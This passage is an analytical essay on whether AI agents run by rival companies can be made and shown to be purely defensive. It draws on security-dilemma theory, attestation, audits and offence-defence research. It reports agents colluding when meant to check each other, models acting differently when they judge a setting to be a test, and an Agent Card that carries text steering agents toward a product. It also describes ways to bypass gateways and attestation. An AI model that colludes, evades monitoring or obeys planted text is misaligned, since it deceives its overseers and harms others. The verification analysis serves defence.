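Retaliation is meant to do harm, so it fails the test of leaving the other side no worse off than if the two had never met. Jervis still counted missiles aimed at cities as defensive, because a state could credibly threaten to use them only if someone attacked it or its closest allies. Using them would bring such terrible retaliation that the same threat could not make a rival give up an established position. Both sides could also have this protection at once, since neither side's ability to strike back removes the other's.

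The test therefore needs an exception for harm that follows an attack. A retaliatory power is defensive if a party that never attacks has nothing to fear from it. Three rules could make an AI agent's retaliatory power defensive in this sense: a narrow trigger, proportionate harm and no first use.

However, an agent could also threaten proportionate harm to win concessions. In Jervis's account, nuclear retaliation would be so disastrous that a state would not use it for lesser aims. He warns that if leaders believe nuclear strikes can be limited, the forces needed for self-protection resemble those useful for aggression. An agent's retaliation, such as blocking a rival's account for a day, would usually be limited and have little downside for the agent. The agent could therefore credibly threaten it over a price as well as over an attack. Enforced rules would have to restrain the agent, because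 the consequences of retaliating would be too small to deter it.

A good trigger depends on acts that both sides can see. Schelling advises tying a threat to overt acts instead of intentions, and leaving little room for judgement about whether to carry it out. He also notes that a visible trigger may have to cover carrying weapons instead of using them, or being near a crime instead of committing it. Such a trigger is clear, but it can catch people who have done nothing wrong. For example, an agent could use "any login from the competitor's addresses with a stolen password" as a clear trigger, but it would then punish the competitor even if an intruder had hijacked the competitor's server.

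False accusations weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent parties. Suppose B would gain 20 by attacking A, and A's retaliation would cost B 30. If A detects 90% of attacks and wrongly accuses B 5% of the time when B has not attacked, attacking raises B's expected punishment from 1.5 to 27. This increase of 25.5 exceeds B's gain, so B is deterred. If A wrongly accuses B 30% of the time, B's expected punishment without attacking is already 9, so attacking adds only 18 and becomes worthwhile.

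If attacks are rare, most punishments will be unjust even at the lower error rate. If 10 of every 1,000 dealings involve an attack, A will retaliate correctly 9 times and wrongly about 50 times. The victim of a mistaken punishment will see an unprovoked attack, and its own agent may retaliate. The retaliation dies out only if each reply is smaller than the last. If every reply does half as much harm as the one before, a mistaken punishment of 30 leads to total harm of about 60. But an agent known to reply at half strength also deters real attackers less.

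A person could check each case before the agent retaliates. Hammond and colleagues note that this may make the threat less credible, because some commitments are believable only if nobody can intervene. They give the example of the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Human checks can also fail. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted the system.

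Too much restraint is also risky. An agent that almost never retaliates may invite attacks, as GPT-5.2's passivity invited escalation in Payne's simulated crises.

The two companies could avoid some of these problems by each leaving a deposit with a neutral third party. If an investigation found that B had attacked A, the third party would pay A from B's deposit. The penalty could not exceed the deposit, A could not seize the money preemptively, and A would not judge its own accusation. This arrangement suits companies that share a legal system better than states.

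The safest retaliation an agent can take alone is to stop cooperating. If A wrongly suspends the shared routes, B loses some savings, but the two can resume the next day. However, the punishment cannot exceed what B gains from the deal. In the original example B gets 50 with a deal and 20 without one, so the threat of losing the deal deters only attacks worth less than 30 to B, even if A detects every one. If A then raises its own alternative to 40, B's gain from the deal falls to 20, and so does A's. A's better alternative does not threaten B, but it leaves both companies with less to lose by attacking each other.

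## How can an agent show others what it is unable to do?

Limits on retaliation, like any other restriction on an agent, reassure only people who can tell that they are in force. The freight company may have a gateway that blocks its agent from reaching any outside machine, but its competitor cannot see the gateway. The competitor also can't rely on the company's description of its agent, because an aggressor with no gateway would say the same thing.

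An agent can show that it can do something by doing it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because it may fail on purpose. The company therefore has to prove something about the agent's surroundings, such as the gateway's rules, instead of its skill. The table compares five kinds of evidence the company could offer.

| Evidence | What it proves | Whom the competitor must trust | What it leaves unproved |
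|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed list of permissions** | The company made this statement and nobody has altered it | The company | Whether the statement is true |
| **Credential from a third party** | The issuer checked a claim or granted a permission | The issuer | What else the agent can do |
| **Gateway log** | Which connections passed through the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway and keeps the log | Traffic by other routes, and what the agent could do tomorrow |
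| **Hardware attestation** | A machine is running a particular program with particular settings | The hardware's maker and whoever can touch the machine | Whether the program's rules are good enough, and what other machines are doing |
| **Outside audit** | What an inspector found during a visit | The auditor | Anything the owner hid or changed later |

### Signatures, credentials and logs

The company signs a list with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the list came from the company and that nobody has changed it. Some agents already publish a file that could carry such a list. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, agents publish an Agent Card that describes what they offer and how other agents can reach them. The protocol makes signatures optional, and a correctly signed card can still contain false claims, as *We Have All the Cards*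 (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out.

A probe of 36.1 million internet domains found 310 valid cards. Two annotators judged 282 of these harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included text telling agents looking for cryptocurrency tools that its own product "should be the top recommendation". The annotators read only the cards, so their labels do not show how the agents behaved.

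A signed list of limits would still have some value because, as Schelling said of tax returns, a false statement can be penalized. If the company signs a promise that its agent never probes outside machines, and the competitor records a probe, the competitor has evidence to show a court. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that include a hash of an agent's list of skills. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the list does, so the owner cannot quietly edit the list and keep the old certificate. But the owner could still give the agent a skill and leave it off the list.

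An independent issuer can check claims about an agent before signing them. In *AgentDID* (2026), a qualified issuer verifies claims such as an agent's compliance with data-protection rules. The paper's sample credential records the agent's test scores for planning and using tools, which are evidence of ability. To certify inability, the issuer would have to audit everything the agent could reach.

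Other credentials grant permissions. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes grants that cannot gain permissions when one agent passes them to another. An agent that may read bookings and send reports can let a helper read bookings but not delete them. This rule works only where someone checks the grants, and an intruder who enters through a software flaw bypasses that check. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a further safeguard in which an intermediary keeps the passwords and makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent has no password to misuse.

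A gateway log is more useful to the competitor because it records what the agent did. The company could edit the log, but sending the competitor a hash of it every hour would make later edits detectable. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the company's business. In a dispute, the company would have to produce a log that matched the hashes. The hashes do not help if the gateway never recorded a connection. Companies would also need a common format, and *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard for sharing such records between organisations has been widely adopted yet.

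### Hardware attestation

With attestation, the competitor relies on a statement signed by the computing platform instead of the company's word. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a similar problem, in which a developer may falsely claim that an agent runs behind a safety filter. A "wrapper" program contains the filter and handles everything that goes in or out of the agent. The wrapper runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest.

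When the wrapper loads, the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement *m*. The developer's agent enters afterwards as a secret input, so *m* does not depend on it. For a message *x*, the wrapper produces a response *r* and computes

$$d=\mathrm{Hash}(x,r)$$

The platform then signs a document containing *m* and *d*. The wrapper's source code is public, so the user can work out what *m* should be. The user also checks the signature and compares *d* with the message and response. If everything matches, the response came through the advertised filter.

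Jin and colleagues ran the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in 100, and the check detected every change. They reported an average delay of 34%. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a basic one that could run the agent without this protection.

This design suits rivals because the rules are public but the agent stays private. The freight company could run its gateway in the same kind of protected environment. The competitor would then learn which connections the gateway allows, but nothing about the model or instructions behind it.

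Proof that a filter ran does not show that it works. One filter that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and a dishonest developer can study its public code to find ways around it. A gateway that refuses every outside connection can fail in fewer ways because it doesn't have to interpret messages. But the program around the agent may have a flaw that lets the agent run commands and bypass the rules.

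Physical access is a greater problem between rivals. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone fits a device between a computer's memory and its slot to extract secrets from the protected area. The machine's owner, whom the competitor distrusts, can easily do this. A guarded data centre run by someone else is safer, but *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that standard attestation reports do not show where a machine is, so an owner could produce a valid report from hardware in its own basement. The paper proposes matching the report with a second one, signed by the cloud provider, to show that the machine is in the provider's data centre.

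An attestation also covers only what the system measures, at the moment it takes the measurement. The Omega system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measures the model, the agent's code, its policy and the graphics processor. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated network of organisations that compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions before the agent runs. The network does this only when a request first enters it, and does not check agents the request reaches later.

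Many owners rent models from providers that offer no such hardware. For them, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests that a checker rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs match, the owner probably used the declared model. However, the checker needs access to the model and the inputs, which may be confidential.

An outside auditor can look for what attestation misses, such as a second internet connection that bypasses the gateway. Both companies have to accept the auditor, and Jin and colleagues doubt that agents from many different platforms will all trust the same one. An audit also goes out of date quickly. The two methods work better together. The auditor can examine the network and record the hash of the approved gateway, and daily attestations can then show that the gateway has not changed. The attestations would not reveal a connection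 that the company installed after the audit.

*AI Identity* points out that none of this verifies intent, since the hardware will run whatever code it receives. This matters less for a purely defensive posture than for most uses of attestation, because the competitor does not need to know the company's intent if it knows the company cannot attack.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied how programs might act if they could read each other first. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program to a shared computer. It builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

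With the aggressor's payoffs from Kydd's model, two players who submit this program earn 1 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a *program equilibrium*. He also proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. Two aggressors could therefore keep the peace if each could read a commitment that the other was unable to revoke.

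Comparing programs' texts is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs count as different and leads both to defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the theory in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer.

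Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on agents with partial information about each other, such as when others can question a model but not see its weights. With more transparency, agents could sustain more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because agents that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. Rival owners would usually welcome the added cooperation, but customers might not if the agents were setting prices.

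The theory assumes that the program a player reads is the one that acts. Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures this, and attestation could do the same between companies. The theory also assumes that reading a program reveals what it will do, but nobody can inspect a large neural network's weights and prove that it will never attack. Two owners could compare hashes to confirm that they use the same weights, but a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and inputs. Showing the weights to a rival would also give the rival a copy of the model, which it could use to search for inputs that cause misbehaviour.

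A gateway's rules may fit on one page, and they apply whatever the model outputs. An owner that wants to show others what its agent cannot do should therefore publish the gateway's code instead of the model's weights.

### Testing a captured agent

Testing a model may reveal something about its intentions even if nobody can read them in its weights. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that this could make it easier to tell espionage from preparation for an attack, a problem Buchanan described. If the intruder is an AI agent that makes its own decisions, analysts may be able to test a captured copy to learn when it would do damage. For instance, they could place it in replicas of different networks and vary the information it receives about a political crisis.

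Lohn expects this to be more useful for investigating an attack than for predicting one, because the people behind a harmless agent could quickly update it to be aggressive. The captured software may also contain no model if the agent's decisions come from a remote server. And the agent may behave differently if it concludes that the replica is an exercise, as some of Anthropic's models wrongly concluded about real networks.

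An owner could instead volunteer a copy of the agent for testing and use attestation to show that the agent it runs is still the version that was tested. The results would remain relevant until the owner changed the agent, so other parties would need to know about changes in advance.

### How much warning a delay gives

Suppose the freight company puts a time lock on its gateway, with a public delay *L* before any loosening of the rules takes effect. If the competitor takes at most *d* to notice the announcement and then needs *R* to prepare, the warning is sufficient when

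$$L-d\geq R$$

Suppose the delay is 24 hours, and the competitor notices within one hour and needs six hours to prepare. It then has at least 23 hours, 17 more than it needs.

If the delay is only ten minutes and the competitor checks once an hour, *L* − *d* is −50 minutes, so the new permission could be in force for up to 50 minutes before the competitor learns of it. If announcements come at random times, the competitor will see only one in six before the change takes effect, and will then have at most ten minutes to do six hours of work. Even constant checking would not give the competitor enough time, because the delay is shorter than the response time. With hourly checks, the delay would have to be at least seven hours.

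A delay that suits one neighbour may be too short for another. A small firm with nobody at work over the weekend might need three days to notice and respond. The company would have to choose a delay long enough for the slowest neighbour it wants to reassure.

The rule that imposes the delay has to be part of the program that the hardware attests, or the company's administrators could remove it. They could also unplug the gateway and connect the agent directly to the internet. The competitor would notice that the attestations had stopped, but perhaps only after an attack had begun. An outside party, such as the company's internet provider, could prevent that bypass by running the gateway on the only line out of the building.

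The calculation is meaningless if the company has a hidden second agent. *L* must be the shortest delay on any agent the company could use, and it is zero for an undeclared agent that already has outbound access. The condition then requires −*d* to be at least *R*, which is impossible if preparing takes any time. The competitor may even be worse off than if it had never heard of the delay, because it may have relaxed its defences, expecting a day's warning.

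Attestation cannot rule out a hidden agent, because it covers only the machines the owner chooses to show. The competitor could ask to see the company's cloud bills, but the company could rent computers under another name. A public delay therefore gives warning only of changes to a known agent, and the competitor still needs permanent defences against unknown ones.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

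Closer inspection might find a hidden agent, but it would also show the inspectors much else. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough for the other side to detect cheating, but not enough to give that side a military advantage.

In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Success would gain the cheater *G*, and each attempt costs *k*. Let *S* be the surplus from the agreement that the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to later payoffs, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

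$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]S\geq \lambda G-k$$

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, since the watcher learns of an attempt either by detecting it or by seeing it succeed. The right side is the expected gain from trying. With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 60 for *G*, 2 for *k* and 20 for *S*, the watcher has to detect at least 37.5% of unsuccessful attempts. If spying detects only 20%, the agreement needs inspections. But if inspectors learn enough about the other side's weaknesses, the watcher may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Then there may be no level of inspection that satisfies both sides.

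Coe and Vaynman assume that arming usually takes many periods, so λ is small. This may not be true of software. If λ were 0.9 in the example, the expected gain from cheating would be 52, while the expected loss could not exceed 20 even with perfect monitoring. An enforced delay would help by making it harder to convert an agent before anyone can react.

Their historical evidence includes Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections because it feared exposing its weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. Limits on large warships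 succeeded because each navy could check the others' ships through espionage.

Vaynman and Volpe's study of 24 technologies helps explain why the conflict between verifying an agreement and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and also *integration*, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

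| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases. States agreed limits on long-range missiles and on weapons in orbit | 16 cases. States agreed many limits, but avoided inspections or tightly restricted them |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases. States agreed some limits, including nuclear ones with intrusive inspections | 5 cases. The only agreement was a ban on biological weapons, which had serious verification problems |

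Cyber weapons are in the bottom right cell, along with drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. States may also have wanted to keep useful weapons, and five cases are too few to prove that the technology itself prevented agreement. But records of talks on anti-satellite weapons support this explanation. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which could approach satellites in orbit, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal information that was too risky to disclose.

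A company's defensive agent has the same two problems. It resembles an offensive one, and an inspector might see the customer records, passwords and unrepaired flaws it works among. Nuclear inspections suggest a partial solution. States accepted them partly because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so inspectors learned little about anything else. An owner could put its gateway on a separate machine that does only that job, so that inspectors would see little else.

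Daley (2026) makes this separation a general requirement in *Proving the Negative* and calls it "filterability". Inspectors should be able to confirm compliance without learning related secrets, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley is discussing a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. For the freight company, a filterable check might report each day only whether the gateway is still running the approved rules.

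Even such narrow answers can reveal more than they seem to. Daley warns that a rival could use a series of them to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially by combining them with data on power use and hiring. Better AI may later extract more from the same records. The freight company's competitor could likewise infer from its announcements when the company was connecting to a new partner. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but says nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement when the adversary is a hostile state.

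He also describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A party that fears spying shares less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand intrusive checks. Better monitoring technology may not break this cycle, because it also improves spying.

Technology also cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley says both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

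### Systems in use and in development

Some of the most developed systems for verifying agents come from payment companies, which have a strong commercial reason to do so. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of a particular transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants confirm an agent's identity, and OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents. These systems can show a merchant that a customer approved a purchase, but not what else the agent could do with the customer's money.

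Public standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a demonstration project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference session that November. The institute was still planning the project at that point.

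The system built by Jin and colleagues is the closest to what rival owners need, because it proves that a public rule was applied to a private agent. But its rule covers the content of an agent's messages, and it is meant to reassure customers. To reassure a competitor, the system would have to enforce network limits with a public delay and sit on a connection the owner could not bypass. No published system appears to combine these features.

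## Is a purely defensive posture worth having when attack is easier?

Proving that its AI agents are purely defensive helps an owner only if it can stay secure without offensive ones. Jervis thought those seeking security could still rely on defensive arms if attack had only a modest advantage. That is harder when the advantage is large, and a senior British security official thinks AI is giving attackers a large advantage, at least for now.

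### When a security-seeker wants offensive arms

Like Glaser, Jervis accepts that a state seeking only security may still want offensive arms. He says this can happen when defence costs too much, when the state must retake lost ground, or when it cannot end a war or help an ally without attacking. These reasons apply only if attacking makes the state safer, which is less often true for the owner of an AI agent.

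Attack can be easier than defense and still be a poor way to protect computer systems. States can use offensive forces in place of defensive ones because destroying an enemy's army removes the threat. But an owner that cannot patch and monitor its systems fast enough would rarely solve that problem by breaking into other people's computers. Its attackers are numerous and often unknown, and they can rent new servers to replace any they lose. Lohn examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis and two colleagues collected, including that attackers can rapidly regenerate their capabilities.

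An intruder usually takes over accounts and machines inside the network owner's boundary, so an agent can recover them without threatening anyone by replacing passwords, wiping machines and restoring backups. Jervis adds that a state could wait to buy weapons for a counter-attack until war seemed likely, unless the aggressor could quickly fortify the territory it had captured. Ransomware resembles this fortification because it encrypts files, but an exploit would not normally decrypt them, and a good backup makes decryption unnecessary. Stolen data is least like captured territory, because deleting one copy does not retrieve the others.

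The difficulty of ending a war by defense alone applies better to AI agents. Jervis cites American naval officers after the Civil War who believed that only destroying an opponent's commerce could force it to accept peace terms. A defensive agent can block the same attacker every night without giving it a reason to stop. The police may arrest the attacker or a hosting company may close its account, but neither is likely if the attacker works from a country that protects it. Even then, offensive tools would help only if the agent's owner knew whom to attack and could do enough damage to make the attacker stop.

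Helping an ally is easier for agents than for states. Jervis observes that states with extensive commitments often have to behave like aggressors, because they may need to attack one country to protect another. An agent can instead defend an ally from inside the ally's network, by invitation. Britain plans to do this on a national scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, in which security companies and open-source developers will build agents that detect and block attacks inside organisations across the country.

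### What AI has changed so far

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

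Attacking was also cheap. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168, and that its fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial internal access than the institute intended. The test therefore shows that the models can find and follow a path through a well-built network, but it doesn't show whether they could do so against active defenders.

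Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to design the network. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC treats the result as a reason for every organisation to reassess its risk, and expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an earlier finding by the institute that such models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the delay matters because it gives defenders time to prepare.

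Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, finds that AI increases the reach and impact of traditional attacks. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that lacked basic protection. In another, from June, an attacker used several agents to find attack techniques in published security research and test malicious code against different security products.

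Attacks seem to have increased only recently. In September the journalist Alexander Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Martin (2026) was reporting in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent frameworks that developers had built for authorised security testing. One of these, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

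According to the NCSC, these frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness and are noisy enough to detect easily, and ordinary security practices would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. This supports a defensive posture, because the victims mostly lacked basic defences and would have gained little from offensive tools. That assessment may change if attackers start to build quieter frameworks.

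The NCSC's forecasts are more alarming than its observations. In early November its chief executive warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. The agency also thought it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

### Why defenders cannot use AI as freely

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why attackers currently gain more from AI. The blog post opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake: "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are ...".

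*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument that attack is easier. An exploit either works or does not, so an attacker's agent gets the kind of clear signal that automated tools handle well, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often cannot tell whether it has succeeded. It also works on the live systems it is protecting, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Defenders therefore need a person to weigh each action and answer for it, which is slow.

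Chismon concludes that organisations cannot yet rely on agents to defend them. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and judging each proposed action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These criteria favour a defensive posture. Blocking an address for an hour has little reach and is easy to undo, while breaking into a suspected attacker's server is unpredictable and may harm a bystander. The difficulty he describes justifies limiting what defensive agents do on their organisation's own systems, but not letting them attack anyone else.

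The NCSC was more hopeful in its annual report in November, predicting that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own their systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency adds that they will realise this advantage only if they invest and use AI in a disciplined way. The two views are compatible if Chismon is describing the next few years and the report describes what well-run organisations could eventually achieve. Some evidence for the report's view comes from DROMOS, a British government project in which AI systems found hundreds of potential security issues in government networks, including critical ones.

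GAO also finds gains for defenders, who use AI to search source code for flaws and sort through large amounts of network data. It lists obstacles including cost, a shortage of skilled staff, poor data sharing and new weaknesses introduced by the AI tools. One of its policy options, requiring human authorisation for consequential AI actions, would make defensive agents safer but slower.

### Eighteen asymmetries

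Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then considered how advances in AI might change each.

| Arguments that defence has the advantage | Arguments that offence has the advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defence can be resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
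| Defenders can provision local resources | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must penetrate all defences | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defence requires reliability |
| Attack takes time | Defence has more bureaucracy |
| Offence risks escalation | Defence has systematic vulnerabilities |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defence has systemic vulnerabilities |

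Chismon's argument combines two entries in the right-hand column, reliability and bureaucracy. The NCSC's more hopeful view rests on the first and third entries on the left. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these asymmetries, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so there is no single answer to which side it will help.

Two of the arguments, that attackers must get through every defence and that they need only one success, can both be true. Suppose every company has three layers of defence, and each layer stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. An attempt gets through all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. An attacker that tries ten companies once each has about an 8% chance of breaking into at least one. If AI lets the attacker try 1,000 companies, it can expect eight successes, even though each company is as safe as before.

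For a single owner, then, what matters is how much AI increases the attempts on its own network. A hundred independent attempts would raise its risk from 0.8% to about 55%. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that has failed against a patched server will usually fail there again. But an agent that searches exhaustively may find a forgotten server that a human attacker would have missed. Closing such openings protects the owner even if offence has the advantage overall.

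According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, if attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as insider threats. Exploits and firewalls are of little use against a dishonest administrator, for example.

### Shields that support an attack

A strong defence can also alarm neighbouring states. Jervis remarks that criminals, like policemen, can use bulletproof vests. An aggressor may want defences to guard one frontier while it attacks across another, or to protect itself if its war goes badly. Defences can also directly protect attacking forces, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did in 1973.

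The same could happen with agents. Suppose a company would gain 20 by attacking a competitor but lose 30 when the competitor retaliated, so it has no reason to attack. If the company then builds a defence that stops half of any retaliation, its expected loss falls to 15 and attacking would bring a net gain of 5. The competitor was safer while the company was vulnerable, so it has some reason to fear even a purely defensive capability.

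Jervis replies that aggressors may want such defences, but a state that relied mostly on them could not menace anyone. In the example, a company that cannot attack gains nothing from being safe against retaliation, because defences make an existing weapon more usable but do not supply one. Egypt, too, needed an army that could cross the Suez Canal as well as its defences.

Some shields are also more clearly defensive than others. Anti-aircraft missiles are more ambiguous than forts because they can advance with the troops, though their short range still makes them more useful in defence. Jervis thinks Israel and the United States would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. A gateway fixed to the owner's internet connection resembles a fort. Software that can protect any rented machine, wherever the owner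 sends it, resembles a mobile missile battery because it could protect machines that are carrying out an attack.

Jervis's reply is less reassuring for software than for armies, because an owner with strong defences could acquire offensive tools quickly, or already have them on a hidden machine. He suggests another safeguard, arguing that the best situation is one in which a state would lose little if others cheated it, but a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Its security is then "mostly passive". A freight company that can survive any intrusion, but depends on its competitor for half its delivery routes, still has a reason to behave well.

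Strong defences may also make an owner calmer about possible threats. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was hard to invade and politically stable, so it could ignore minor wars and revolutions on the Continent. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics, because it might be too late to act once an aggressor had shown itself. Likewise, an owner with weak defences may feel that it has to investigate every suspicious server before the next attack, while an owner with strong ones can wait for better evidence.

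### The cost of appearing weak

An agent that visibly gives up offensive tools reassures security-seekers, but it may also lead aggressors to think they can attack without retaliation. Jervis asks the same question about nuclear weapons, namely whether a side that fails to match its rival's build-up will look weak and "thereby invite predation". He also notes that observers read more into a great power's retreat than a small power's. A large technology company that gave up its offensive tools might therefore attract more attention than a small business that never had any.

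To see when giving up the tools is worthwhile, suppose the owner faces one other party, which is an aggressor with probability *q*.

- If the other party is a security-seeker, the owner gets 10 from cooperation if it has given up its offensive tools, and only 4 if it keeps them, because the other party trusts it less.
- If the other party is an aggressor, it always attacks an owner without offensive tools, but attacks an owner that has them only half the time.
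- An attack gets through the owner's defences with probability *f*, and then costs the owner 40.

Giving up the tools gains 6 from a security-seeker. Against an aggressor it means half an extra attack on average, at an expected cost of 0.5 × 40 × *f*, or 20*f*. The net benefit is

$$6(1-q)-20qf$$

| Chance that the other party is an aggressor | Strong defence (*f* = 0.1) | Moderate defence (*f* = 0.5) | Weak defence (*f* = 0.9) |
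|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | +5.2 | +4.4 | +3.6 |
| **30%** | +3.6 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| **60%** | +1.2 | −3.6 | −8.4 |

An owner with a weak defence should keep its offensive tools if the chance of facing an aggressor is above 25%, but an owner with a strong defence should keep them only if that chance is above 75%. Improving the defence therefore protects the owner and makes it reasonable to give up offensive tools even when the risk of facing an aggressor is higher.

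The result depends most on the assumption that offensive tools deter half of all attacks. That is a high estimate for computer networks, where victims often cannot identify the attacker. If the tools deterred only one attack in ten, the extra loss from giving them up would fall from 20*f* to 4*f*, and even an owner with a weak defence should give them up unless the chance of facing an aggressor exceeded 62.5%. If they deterred no attacks, the owner would lose nothing by giving them up in this example.

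*q* should also cover only aggressors who would notice the owner's posture and act on it, meaning identifiable rivals who study the company before deciding whether to attack. A criminal who scans thousands of companies for old passwords has probably not checked whether the freight company can hit back. Such criminals will attack anyway, so they raise the value of a good defence without making restraint more dangerous.

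An owner can also show resolve without offensive arms. Jervis thinks states judge whether a rival will stand firm in a particular dispute, and that two states can both show they will protect what matters most to them. The freight company could refuse every ransom demand and report each intrusion to the police, which would discourage an extortionist without frightening a competitor.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

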